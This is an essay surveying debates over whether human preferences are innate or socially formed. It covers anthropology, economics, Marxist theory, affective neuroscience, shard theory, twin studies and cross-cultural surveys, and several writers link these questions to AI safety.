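The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz rejected the idea that culture is a layer on top of biology. In *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, he argues that humans are "incomplete or unfinished animals" who complete themselves through particular forms of culture, such as Javanese or Hopi, rather than through culture in general.

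Geertz's argument draws on evolution. Human ancestors were making tools and living in organised groups long before the brain reached its present size, so the brain evolved in creatures that already depended on culture. Beavers build dams largely on instructions in their genes, but people need plans, techniques and some idea of why a dam is worth building, which they get from other people. In a lecture at Chicago, Geertz compared culture to a computer program and called man the animal "most desperately dependent" on such controls from outside the body.

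Geertz concludes that there is no human nature independent of culture. Someone who grew up without any culture would hardly be able to function, so she would not display natural human wants in a pure form. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find a person's real preferences by subtracting the influence of society.

People can still have something in common if social conditions form their preferences. All humans depend on culture, and Geertz accepts that the capacity to speak is innate even though English is not. He also thinks that people everywhere want to make sense of their experience. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes him calling this desire as real and pressing as "the more familiar biological needs". He therefore accepts those needs and adds another, which would fit under "understanding" on Max-Neef's list.

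### Wants that production creates

Economists have often taken people's wants as given and asked how well an economy satisfies them. Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, objected that in a rich country, production creates many of the wants it satisfies. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and firms' advertising makes them want more. He called this the dependence effect.

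Galbraith doubts that a rich country gains much by producing still more consumer goods, because producing them can create the desire for them. He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. If the man did nothing to bring on the demons, it makes sense to find him shirts. But if he has been raising them himself, and every purchase stirs them up further, it might be better to reduce the number of demons. Galbraith thinks hunger is different, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

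Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepts that people learn most of their wants by seeing what others enjoy, and suggests that the innate ones are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denies that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, but few people would call literature worthless for that reason. He adds that producers together influence people's tastes, but no single producer can determine what a particular customer wants.

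Hayek is right that Galbraith's conclusion doesn't follow from the social origin of a want alone. Galbraith must also show that people are no better off for having acquired and satisfied the want, which may be true of some silk shirts and false of most novels. The two also disagree about how much power sellers have, and the evidence for Galbraith's view is weaker than one might expect. Studies from the 1950s found that personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people change brands of food and soap. Although they drew opposite political conclusions, both economists thought that most of what people want in a rich society is learned.

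### Five ways institutions could change people

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) surveys how markets and other economic institutions might affect what people want. He first distinguishes changes in preferences from changes in circumstances. Suppose a nurse's rent goes up and she starts taking extra shifts. Her circumstances have changed, but her preferences may not have. If the rent falls again and she keeps taking the shifts because she has come to care more about money, her preferences have changed. Economists call preferences endogenous when the institutions in which people make choices have helped form them.

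One of the five channels Bowles describes is framing, the way a situation presents a choice. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, one player divided ten dollars with another. When the experimenters called this an "exchange" and gave the dividing role to whoever had done better in a quiz, players offered significantly less. Bowles thinks the market-like setting probably evoked a selfishness the players already had, since people from the same pool behaved generously in one setting and selfishly in another. He also knew of no evidence that the effect outlasts the frame.

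Rewards can also change motivation. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, researchers offered some of them money. The offer made those whose past donations showed strong motivation substantially less likely to give. It slightly increased giving among the less motivated, but not by a statistically significant amount. Bowles attributes such results to a fundamental desire to feel competent and self-determined, which is close to what Deci and Ryan describe as innate needs. If he is right, rewards have this effect only because people bring a motive to the market that the market didn't create. Rewards don't always have this effect. In *Economic incentives and social preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives could either weaken or strengthen people's concern for others.

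Institutions also influence which norms are worth having. In Thailand, buyers of wholesale rice can check its quality on the spot, so they can deal with strangers. Buyers of raw rubber can't judge its quality at the time of purchase, so that trade relies on personal relationships and trust. Bowles argues that a reputation for honesty benefits people more when they meet repeatedly and know one another than when they trade in an anonymous market, so fewer people in anonymous markets will become honest. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter 2005) reports experiments in which people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings, and market competition further reduced their regard for others.

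People's work may affect what they value and do elsewhere. Melvin Kohn and his colleagues surveyed male employees in Japan, Poland and the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that men who made more of their own decisions at work also valued self-direction more in raising children and in leisure. Independent men might have chosen independent jobs, so Kohn's team followed people over time in related studies and found influence in both directions. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in leisure and politics, and the pattern was significant in eight of nine groups. This is better evidence of changed preferences than the laboratory games, because the change appears outside the situation that produced it.

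The last channel is how children acquire values. A 1959 study of 79 mostly non-literate societies compared how people made a living with how they raised their children. Stratified farming societies tended to train children to obey, and hunter-gatherers tended to encourage independence. The researchers thought one could predict with considerable accuracy, from a society's economy alone, whether it emphasized obedience or independence.

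Bowles also gives a model of how customs spread. Suppose that a share p of a town has habit x, such as going for a drink after work, and everyone else has habit y, going straight home. The next generation copies x at the rate

r_x = ασ(p − k) + (1 − α)(b_x − b_y) + 1.

Here b_x and b_y are the benefits people get from the two habits, and α is the weight learners give to conformity rather than benefits. The number σ sets how strongly they respond to a habit's popularity, and k is the share at which popularity has no effect. The rate for y has the same form, with p and k swapped, and b_x and b_y swapped.

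Suppose going for a drink is worse for people than going home by 0.1, and let α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5. In a town where 70% of people drink after work, the rates r_x and r_y are 1.05 and 0.95, so the share rises to about 72% in the next generation. In a town that starts at 50%, the rates are reversed and the share falls to 47.5%. The tipping point is 60%. The towns end up with opposite customs even though their people learn in the same way and would benefit equally from going home. However, the tendency to conform is fixed in the model, and Bowles allows that it may have evolved genetically.

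He writes that few of the five effects have enough empirical support to convince a confirmed sceptic, though he finds most of them plausible. Institutional changes that people didn't bring about themselves would provide a stricter test.

### Three claims of different strength

These writers often use similar language for claims that differ a good deal. The differences are easier to see if a person's reward for an option a is a sum over her motives:

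R(a) = w₁m₁(a) + w₂m₂(a) + …

Each m measures how well the option serves one motive, such as hunger or the wish for company, and each w is the weight she gives that motive.

The weak claim is that social structure determines which things satisfy a person's motives. It affects the m's, so fish serves a man's hunger and self-respect in one place and only his hunger in another. The middle claim is that structure also sets the weights, which would explain why the two nurses from earlier weigh money and company differently. The strong claim is that structure creates the motives themselves, so a different society could add a term to the sum or remove one.

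| Writer | What society forms | What was there already | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galbraith | Wants for most consumer goods | Hunger | Weak, perhaps middle |
| Bourdieu | Tastes, and how much each consideration counts | The body and its appetites | Middle |
| Bowles | Most adult likes, norms and habits of mind | Some innate likes and dislikes | Middle |
| Geertz | Every particular way of living | Biological needs and a need for meaning | Between middle and strong |
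| Hayek | Nearly all wants | Wants for food, shelter and sex | Strong, with three exceptions |
| Durkheim | Jealousy, family feeling, religious feeling | Bodily functions and vague predispositions | Strong, outside the body |

Some of these placements are debatable. When Hayek says that people learn to want novels, he might mean that they acquire a new motive, or only that they discover a new way to satisfy their curiosity. On the second reading his claim is weak, and Max-Neef could accept it. Bowles is easier to place. He quotes psychologists who think people are born liking sweet tastes and disliking bitter ones and pain, but acquire almost all their adult likes and dislikes.

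The middle and strong claims are also hard to tell apart by watching people, because a motive with a weight of zero affects behaviour no more than a motive that doesn't exist. They differ mainly in what they imply about the future. If society only sets weights, a new kind of economy will change the weights of motives that people already have. If society creates motives, people in that economy may come to want things for reasons that nobody has had before, and no amount of past data would reveal those reasons.

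Most of the evidence supports the weak and middle claims. French workers' dislike of fish, for instance, doesn't show that society created their hunger, or even their wish to be respected as men.

### Whether Marx denied human nature

Marx is missing from the table because his place in it depends on how one reads the sixth thesis. In *Marx and Human Nature* (1983), the political theorist Norman Geras set out three readings, which McLellan summarises in *Marx's Concept of Human Nature*. Marx could mean that social relations condition human nature, that human nature shows itself in social relations, or that social relations determine human nature completely.

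Only the last reading rules out a human nature. If social relations merely condition people, something else must also help shape them, and part of it could be permanent and natural. If human nature shows itself in social relations, people can share the same underlying traits even though those relations vary.

Geras then asks which reading fits the rest of Marx's work. Marx writes in manuscripts from 1844, which Ted Benton quotes, that man must remain in continuous interchange with nature "if he is not to die". This passage alone won't persuade followers of the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that Marx abandoned the idea of human nature in 1845, but there is later evidence. In *Capital*, Marx criticises the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham for failing to study human nature in general before asking how each historical period modifies it. Marx and Engels also wrote a passage in *The German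 Ideology*, later crossed out, that distinguishes desires that exist under all social relations, and change only in form and direction, from desires that a particular society produces.

That distinction applies the weak claim to some desires and the strong claim to others. Since the authors deleted the passage, it is weak evidence by itself. Geras also argues more broadly, according to Penguin Random House's description of the book, that human nature has both an explanatory and a normative role in Marx's later writings. Marx explains history by the ways people produce what they need to live, so he must assume that they need something. He also condemns capitalism for stunting workers, and it's hard to see what it could stunt if people were nothing but their social relations.

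Supporters of the strong interpretation can cite Marx's 1847 remark that all history is a continuous transformation of human nature. But human nature could change a great deal without social relations being its only cause. Geras probably has the better case about Marx, though Marx's belief in human nature doesn't prove that it exists.

### Chomsky against Foucault

Chomsky and Foucault (1971), in *Human Nature*, disagreed about whether the concept has any scientific use. Noam Chomsky was a linguist and Michel Foucault a philosopher and historian of ideas, and they met in Eindhoven for a series organised by Dutch television. (Foucault edited the transcript before publication, according to Philosophy Overdose (2024), in *Chomsky-Foucault Debate on Power vs Justice (1971)*, so it departs from the recording in places.)

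Chomsky argues from the fact that children hear a limited and messy sample of a language, yet learn to produce and understand sentences they have never heard. Children with very different experience arrive at much the same system, and the world's languages vary only within narrow limits. Chomsky thinks the only possible explanation is that children start with a detailed innate scheme of what a human language can be. He assumes that similar schemes underlie other kinds of thought and behaviour, and he calls the whole collection human nature. He says that a child from twenty thousand years ago would learn what everyone else learns if she grew up today.

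Chomsky then moves from language to politics. He believes that people have a fundamental need for creative work, free of arbitrary coercion, and that a decent society would give it as much room as possible. The evidence about language doesn't establish this need. Children's rapid learning may require an innate scheme for grammar, but Chomsky describes no comparable feat that would require an innate need for creative work. Language is also an awkward model for shared wants, because children with the same innate scheme still grow up speaking different languages, such as Dutch and Japanese.

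Foucault doubts that human nature is a scientific concept. He compares it to the idea of life in biology, which in his view marked out a field of study without explaining anything in it. Linguists didn't discover how consonants change by studying human nature. He would look outside the mind, in economics, technology, politics and class struggle, for the origin of the rules that govern what people can think and say. The scientific study of madness in the West seems to him to have depended on a particular economic and social situation. Chomsky answers that a discovery requires both a certain kind of mind and certain social conditions, and that he and Foucault are studying different halves of the explanation. Foucault doesn't really dispute that minds apply the rules.

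They disagree more directly about politics. Foucault warns that anyone who describes what people would be like without social repression is likely to borrow the description from her own society. For example, socialists around 1900 believed that capitalism had alienated people from their true nature. He says that when they imagined that nature set free, they pictured bourgeois families and art, which the Soviet Union then reproduced.

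Chomsky agrees that social conditions partly shape any concept of human nature, and thinks his own is almost certainly wrong in some respects. But he argues that people have to act on partial knowledge, and that they can't aim at a better society without some idea of what would be better for human beings. He also believes that justice has an absolute basis in fundamental human qualities, though he admits that he couldn't spell it out. Foucault closes by answering that human nature and justice are notions formed within one civilisation and its class system, and that nobody can use them to justify overthrowing that system.

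This last step is doubtful. People can learn something true with concepts that only their own society has. Scientists developed the concept of vitamin C in the twentieth century, but sailors had been dying for lack of the vitamin for hundreds of years. Foucault's Soviet example is more useful as a warning about lists of needs. Writers who value independent thought may mistake a local ideal for a universal need. Chomsky's creative work and Doyal and Gough's critical autonomy are more likely than nutrition to be mistakes of this kind.

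### Hunger, pain and attachment

Anyone who makes the strong claim that social conditions form all motives also has to explain why a newborn cries for milk before her parents have taught her anything. Marx offered perhaps the best structuralist reply in his notes of 1857. He grants that hunger is hunger, but says that hunger satisfied by eating cooked meat with a knife and fork is different from hunger satisfied by tearing at raw meat with the hands.

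This view has some support, since a hungry person usually wants a familiar kind of meal. But long deprivation makes most people much less particular, which suggests that the same drive underlies both the hunger for a familiar meal and the hunger for any food at all. Some people starve rather than eat a forbidden food, but they still feel hungry, so their refusal shows that a learned value can outweigh the drive without removing it.

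Pain presents a similar problem. Children in many families learn to enjoy the burn of chilli, which infants reject, so experience can reverse some innate dislikes. But it doesn't seem able to substitute for the innate dislike of pain. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and even with careful parents they often injure themselves badly. Societies also use pain to punish, and a beating could hardly teach a child anything if she didn't already mind being hurt.

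Infant attachment is harder for structuralists to explain because it is a social motive, and Durkheim attributed social motives to society. In the second half of their first year, babies typically become attached to particular people and protest when those people leave, long before they understand class or kinship. Families differ in who looks after the baby, and an infant who never has a steady caregiver may not form a normal attachment, so the motive does depend on social conditions. But children who grow up in institutions without such a caregiver often suffer lasting harm, as one would expect if they had lacked something they needed. Durkheim could still be right about filial piety, the adult sense of what one owes one's parents, because an infant's distress at separation doesn't involve any idea of duty.

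A more defensible strong claim is that society creates further motives out of these innate ones. Praise can teach a child patriotism only if she already wants approval. But once she has learned it, she may be willing to die for her country even when nobody is there to approve. Whether such a motive has become independent of the drives that helped form it depends on how learning works, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge has tried to describe in computational terms.

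## How far innate drives determine what people come to value

Suppose a soldier who learned patriotism through praise dies for his country where nobody can see him. He may have come to value his country independently of praise, or he may still be motivated by what he imagines his comrades would think. In the first case, a list of innate drives explains much less about adult values. Anyone who thinks that drives explain a great deal also has to explain how genes could lead a child to care about a flag when they don't encode what a flag looks like.

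### Seven emotional systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that all mammals share seven emotional systems, which depend mainly on evolutionarily old regions deep beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the same words in everyday use. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises the seven systems from a book by Panksepp and Lucy Biven.

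| System | What it moves an animal to do |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore, and look for food, shelter or whatever else it lacks |
| RAGE | Attack a particular threat |
| FEAR | Freeze, and later flee |
| LUST | Court and mate |
| CARE | Nurture its young and others close to it |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Look for company after separation |
| PLAY | Romp with others, taking turns at being on top |

The systems often work together. A mother looking for food for her young relies on SEEKING, and feeding them engages CARE. An infant's distress when its parents leave, which is hard for structuralists to explain, would come from PANIC/GRIEF. In Panksepp's experiments, rats that lost their cortex soon after birth still played, which supports his claim that the systems lie below the cortex. Other neuroscientists object that a circuit can make a rat freeze without making it feel afraid. This objection matters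 less for the origin of values, because a circuit can influence what an animal learns to pursue even if it produces no feeling.

Sarma and Hay propose that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They think people's elaborate values developed from a simple base through thought and history, so some disagreements over values may be shallower than they look. For example, if one friend asks for Indian food but really wants something spicy, and another asks for Italian but really wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will please both. They suggest that a very intelligent AI system might find similar solutions to conflicts between cultures.

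One dinner can satisfy both a wish for spice and a wish for noodles because the two fit on one plate. But shared motives can also cause conflicts. Two families who need the same field to feed their children are at odds because CARE, the drive to nurture, motivates both families.

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offer a different list: the reward systems that all mammals share, possibly including curiosity; human elaborations of those systems, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts; and the products of deliberation and culture. The second item is a significant change because it allows that humans may have rewards that rats lack. Sarma and colleagues also warn that many findings in psychology and biology may not replicate, and began collecting studies for other researchers to repeat. Neither list specifies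 how much each part contributes, or how a reward system beneath the cortex could respond to something as abstract as belonging to a group.

### How innate rewards could attach to learned ideas

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safer, proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum (a deeper region involved in habits), begins life with random connections. Genes specify the circuits of the steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem. These circuits issue innate rewards and punishments, so that eating when hungry is good and pain is bad.

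The brain's rewards train a person, whereas the reward function R that an observer infers from her choices summarises what she ends up pursuing. A woman who never drinks because of what alcohol did to her father has an R that ranks beer low, even if a glass of it would produce a strong reward in her brain.

The learning subsystem stores everything a person knows as unlabeled patterns. In the web version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last revised November 2025), Byrnes imagines an entry that links pattern 387294 to pattern 579823. When a woman hears that a colleague admires her, some pattern in her cortex represents that fact. The pattern formed during her lifetime, so her genes can't have specified where it would be or what it would mean. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The news pleases her, so the steering subsystem must still somehow react to the pattern.

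His solution starts with crude detectors. Part of the brainstem responds to things that skitter, including many spiders, but it also reacts to centipedes and misses spiders that keep still. When it responds, the body tenses. Other regions, mainly the amygdala and parts of the striatum, learn to predict this tension from whatever the cortex represents at the time. After enough encounters, the word "spider" or a certain corner of the basement can make someone tense on its own. Genes can therefore produce this reaction by building the detector and the predictor, without having to locate the concept of a spider in the cortex.

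A predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs past, he might learn to tense up when he thinks of her. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider first, and by switching off this kind of learning while a person is only imagining or remembering.

Feelings about other people require a further step. When a man sees his colleague Zoe walk in, innate detectors for faces, voices and gait signal that another person is there. Byrnes proposes that this signal briefly withdraws attention from the man's own bodily feelings, so any feeling his cortex represents at that moment is one it associates with Zoe. A predictor that learned from his own stress then responds to hers, which gives the steering subsystem a usable sign of how she seems to feel.

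Byrnes then adds an innate variable for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and another for how much is at stake. In simplified form,

reward ≈ a × f × p,

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and a rises with the stakes. If a friendly neighbour is upset, with p = −1, f = 1 and a = 1, the man gets a reward of −1. If his friendly boss is upset, a might be 2 and the reward −2. If an enemy is upset, f is negative, the product becomes positive, and he enjoys it.

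People react strongly when someone turns to look at them, and that person is usually thinking about them at that moment. The circuit would therefore often reward people for pleasing someone who is paying attention to them. Byrnes thinks this produces a drive to be liked and admired, which he believes is central to seeking status and following norms. The same circuit could also produce quite different adults. For example, a girl who reacts reliably to eye contact but hardly reacts to people in the background would get most of her social rewards from admiration. She might grow up caring more about being admired than about how other people are doing.

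If Byrnes is right, genes make people find approval rewarding, especially from those who matter to them, while society largely determines who matters and what they approve of. The nurse's refusal to eat ham could therefore come from both an innate drive and her family's religion. In another family, the same drive could have led her to serve ham at Christmas.

### How good the evidence for the mechanism is

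Byrnes considers the two subsystems, the crude detectors, and the predictors "rock-solid", and feels fairly good about his account of how people read one another's feelings. But he describes his specific circuits for compassion and admiration as speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where in the steering subsystem the signal for another person's presence might be. In experiments, rats free trapped companions, but only those they feel friendly towards. This fits his model, though he admits that simpler explanations would fit too, such as rats finding a companion's happy squeak rewarding.

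*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers a different kind of support for Byrnes's view. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that neurons are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex repeats much the same types. We would expect this pattern if the cortex were a general learning device and the deeper regions contained many separate innate rules. However, the two researchers who wrote the paper thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, so their agreement with him isn't independent.

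The variety of cells also doesn't show which motives are innate. Some of it must serve jobs like swallowing, which alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles. Experiments on rodents provide better evidence. By stimulating particular groups of cells, researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and even something like the experience of isolation, but nobody has done the equivalent for a sense of justice.

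### Whether genes can specify a fear of death

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed shard theory partly from Byrnes's picture of the brain, draw a stronger conclusion from the grounding problem. They argue that a child learns what death is, and the concept may end up in a different place in each brain. Genes can't scan the brain to find it, so they can't build a circuit that responds when, and only when, someone thinks about death. The same would apply to most of what people value, so genes would have to work through simpler signals such as pain.

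According to the theory, values form when a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. A person accumulates many of these learned influences on her decisions, called shards, each of which affects her only in some situations. One contributor to *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* argues that people with identical reward circuitry would still acquire very different values, because each would have been rewarded for different strategies.

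The same contributor thinks that early values influence which later ones a person accepts. A man who learned as a child not to steal may reject utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, because it could justify robbing a bank. Or he may accept a version with a rule against theft. This would explain why childhood matters so much for values. It is harder to believe the further claim that people like a varied world because the brain's circuits tend to preserve themselves. Curiosity or the usefulness of having many foods and tools would explain this preference more simply.

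The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to shard theory that its argument would rule out too much, since genes build the spine and the heart without being able to scan an adult body to find them. A gene tends to spread if it changes development in a way that helps its carriers. If scientists can't imagine how genes could produce a fear of death, Miller thinks that doesn't show that genes can't produce one.

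He is right about evolution, but the comparison with the heart is doubtful. The heart forms in about the same place in every embryo, so cells can build it by responding to their neighbours. A concept of death that a child pieces together from funerals and stories may have no such fixed place in the brain. Newborns can blink without practice, but they show no abstract fear of dying.

Defenders of shard theory accept that evolution can make people more likely to fear death or favour their own group, but deny that it can do so by targeting those concepts directly. One defender imagined frogs that learn to recognise dangerous undercurrents, which no innate detector could sense. Evolution might be unable to make the frogs fear the undercurrents themselves, but it could make them dislike the kind of water where undercurrents occur. An observer could easily mistake their avoidance of that water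 for an innate fear of undercurrents.

Byrnes's account of predictors suggests that shard theory's conclusion is a little too strong. Genes can influence how a person reacts to a learned concept if some crude cue regularly accompanies it, as skittering accompanies spiders. Crying and facial expressions could provide such cues for other people's distress. Such a cue is much harder to think of for money or constitutional government, so genes probably affect how much people value those only indirectly, if at all.

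### What twin studies measure

Miller's other argument was that values are heritable. If only upbringing formed them, children who grew up together should be equally alike in their values whatever their genes. Researchers test this with twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If r_I and r_F are the correlations between identical twins and between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of heritability is

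h² = 2(r_I − r_F).

Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked 273 pairs of adult male twins how religious they were. The correlation was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. Doubling the gap gives a simple estimate that genes account for 40% of the differences in the men's religiousness. A fuller statistical model attributed 44% of the differences to genes and 18% to the environment that twins had shared. When the men recalled how religious they had been while growing up, the model attributed 12% of the differences in their answers to genes and 56% to the shared environment.

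Memories of adolescence are unreliable, but the change makes sense. A boy may go to church because his parents take him, and his temperament may matter more once he can decide for himself. The change also shows that living longer in a culture doesn't necessarily make people's values less heritable.

Estimates for other traits are often similar. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined about fifty years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49% across all the traits studied. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) studied American twins and attributed more than 40% of the differences in general political conservatism to genes, but only about 14% of the differences in party affiliation, which depended much more on the shared environment. Genes may therefore influence a person's general outlook more than the group through which she expresses it.

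These figures could be too high if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If people tend to marry those with similar values, their fraternal twins will be more alike genetically than the formula assumes, and the figures will be too low.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't measure how much of one man's religion came from his genes, because heritability concerns only differences between people:

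h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E),

where V_G is the variation that goes with genetic differences and V_E is the rest. If V_G is 4 and V_E is 6, heritability is 40%. Suppose the country then gives every child much the same schooling, and V_E falls to 2. Heritability rises to 67%, though nobody's genes have changed.

Twin studies measure differences between people, so they would also fail to detect an innate drive that everyone had to the same degree, just as they don't detect the genes for legs. High heritability can also have an entirely social cause. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that keeps red-haired children out of school. Illiteracy would be heritable there because children inherit the hair color that keeps them out of school.

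Miller's evidence counts against the idea that people's values differ only because of their experiences. Shard theory doesn't depend on that idea, since it is compatible with genes making one child respond more to praise than another. The evidence is also less of a problem for structuralists than it may seem, because twins in the same study have usually grown up in the same country at the same time, and comparing them can't reveal the effect of an institution that influenced them all.

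### When basic needs are met

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, gives culture a much larger role. He accepts that hunger, thirst and pain train people powerfully. But most people in rich countries easily meet their basic needs, so he thinks they rarely experience strong innate rewards. He thinks they often decide how to spend their time by relying on their sense of what they *should* do, which they have learned from other people.

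On his account, a person's cortex learns to predict what she sees and hears, including a lot of talk about good and bad behaviour. To predict that talk well, it has to represent concepts such as honesty and courage, much as a language model does. She can then plan by imagining what an honest person would do, even without an innate reward for honesty.

Millidge thinks these concepts gain much of their motivating force by association. The brain represents ideas that often occur together in similar ways, and a liking for one spreads to the other. Suppose two numbers describe each idea, and a woman's liking for an idea equals the first number. Freedom is at (1, 0), so she values it at 1, and some tax policy is at (0, 1), so she values it at 0. After she has heard the two together hundreds of times, the policy has moved to (0.6, 0.8) and she values it at 0.6, though it has never benefited her.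 Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way, and that the same process explains why people who agree on one political issue often agree on others that have no logical connection to it.

The cortex also sends signals to the regions that produce reward signals, which helps people stay calm when they see a photograph of a snake. Millidge thinks this connection also allows learned concepts to act as new rewards, which then train further behaviour. If so, the soldier's patriotism could become largely independent of the praise that first reinforced it.

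This would explain why a conversation or a book can change someone's values, and why people often hold contradictory values. But Millidge admits that his account goes well beyond what neuroscientists have established and is almost certainly wrong in many respects.

Millidge says that perhaps his strongest disagreement with Byrnes is about which parts of the brain to study. Byrnes wants to understand the innate reward circuits beneath the cortex. Millidge thinks most of the values people would want in an AI system come from culture and take shape in the cortex, so he would study the concepts there and how they become linked to reward.

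Byrnes answered that someone who is neither hungry nor cold still cares about social status, and that impressing friends is as much an innate reward as eating when hungry. He also doubted that words are especially important, since some people have trouble putting their values into words. But he thought part of the disagreement was about AI. He expects advanced systems to depend more deeply on reinforcement learning than language models do. He said he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he shared what he took to be Millidge's expectations.

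In their exchange, Millidge agreed that status is rewarding even to people who have enough to eat, but doubted that it directly explains almost all behaviour. Byrnes shared his doubt about "directly" and gave integrity as an example. Social drives helped make him value integrity, but he now feels some motivation to act with it even when he knows he won't get caught. Both accounts therefore allow for a soldier who gives his life when no one is watching.

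They still differ over how much innate social rewards influence adults from day to day. Byrnes has the better case, that such rewards are frequent, because loneliness and embarrassment are unpleasant however well a person has eaten. But culture would still matter even if the rewards were frequent, because when the reward is other people's approval, culture affects what a person has to do to get it.

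### Accidents of biology and history

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that both the biological and the cultural sources of human values depended on luck. They start from the way people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. They guess that human ancestors needed to predict one another and did so by using their own brains as models of others. In their account, imagining another's pain was never fully separate from feeling it, and this became one of the roots of kindness.

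Other intelligent species might not have developed a general goodwill towards others. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might instead care about relatives according to how many genes they share, and so care much less about one who shares an eighth of their genes than about one who shares half.

Byrnes's model makes sympathy look less accidental. If the brain learned every time a person winced at someone else's injury, it would soon find that the injury doesn't hurt its own body, and the reaction should fade. In his model, dedicated circuits in the steering subsystem prevent this by controlling when the brain learns. These circuits probably lasted because they were useful, but they were useful to animals that lived in a particular kind of group, so sympathy could still depend on circumstances that other species never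 faced.

The cultural half of the argument is about slavery. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that all are equal in his eyes, played an important part in ending most slavery. They would like to believe that people would have come to oppose slavery without it, but they don't think history happened that way. Their evidence can't settle the question, because we can't observe a history without Christian universalism. Slaveholders also quoted the Bible, and enslaved people in Haiti had their own reasons to revolt.

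Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from these accidents that an AI system with a very different history probably won't become kind by itself. They also guess that facts would resolve some moral disagreements between people, but not all. For example, legislators who disagreed about regulation could agree to restrict leaded petrol once they knew that it damaged children's brains. The remaining disagreements are a problem for Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which needs people's wishes to largely agree once they know more.

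A value can arise by accident and still be stable. If sympathy depends on complex innate machinery, nearly everyone should have that machinery now, for the reasons Tooby and Cosmides gave. Values that arose through cultural accidents are less secure. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has much evidence on whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two without a religion that teaches universalism.

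### Observations that would separate the accounts

Byrnes and Millidge agree about much of ordinary behaviour, so unusual cases are more informative. People with strong psychopathic traits generally hear the same moral talk as everyone else and can often say which acts are wrong, yet they seem to care much less. This suggests that learning a moral concept isn't enough to make someone care about it. Millidge could reply that the concepts never became linked to reward in these people, but this would give the reward system a larger role. Many people with these traits had violent or neglectful childhoods, so genes may not be the main cause of the traits.

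Researchers could test Millidge's claim about association by repeatedly pairing an unfamiliar cause with ideas that people already admire, then asking those people months later to make a private donation. If they gave more than a comparison group and the effect lasted without anyone's approval, Millidge's account would gain support. Byrnes's model seems to imply that the effect would usually weaken unless something continued to reward it. However, people can imagine approval, so keeping a donation private doesn't remove the social reward.

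Experiments on animals could test Byrnes's mechanism more directly. He suggests finding an innate face detector and then checking each place that receives its signals. If researchers found and blocked the signal for another animal's presence, the animal being tested should have trouble learning to help its companions but still learn normally about food. If it still learned to help them as before, that would be evidence against the model, at least for that species.

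A universal fear of death wouldn't settle the argument between Miller and the shard theorists. One participant in the debate suggested that people find death terrifying as soon as they understand it, because dying would leave them unable to do anything. If so, the same fear could arise in every culture without genes that specify it. Better evidence for Miller would be a strong reaction to an abstract idea that appeared in every child, had no obvious cue, and didn't follow from other things the child already wanted.

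Sarma and Hay suggest testing whether human values have a mammalian base by having a system infer goals from two large collections of videos, one of humans only and one of other mammals only, and comparing the results. They also propose comparing videos from different cultures. If Byrnes is right about approval, people should seek it in every culture, even if cultures approve of opposite behaviors.

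## What varies and what does not across societies

Nobody has yet run the comparison of videos that Sarma and Hay suggested, but researchers have compared many societies by giving people questionnaires, scented pens and real money to divide. If human preferences have a shared biological basis, something should stay the same across these societies, though not necessarily the preferences themselves. For example, people in two countries might suffer equally from loneliness even if people in one value company much more.

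### Needs and well-being

Louis Tay and Ed Diener made the widest comparison of needs in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup polls of about 60,000 people in 123 countries. Interviewers asked people whether they had lacked money for food, whether they had someone to count on, and whether others had treated them with respect the day before, among other questions. Tay and Diener sorted the answers into six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. They compared these answers with how highly people rated their lives and how they had been feeling.

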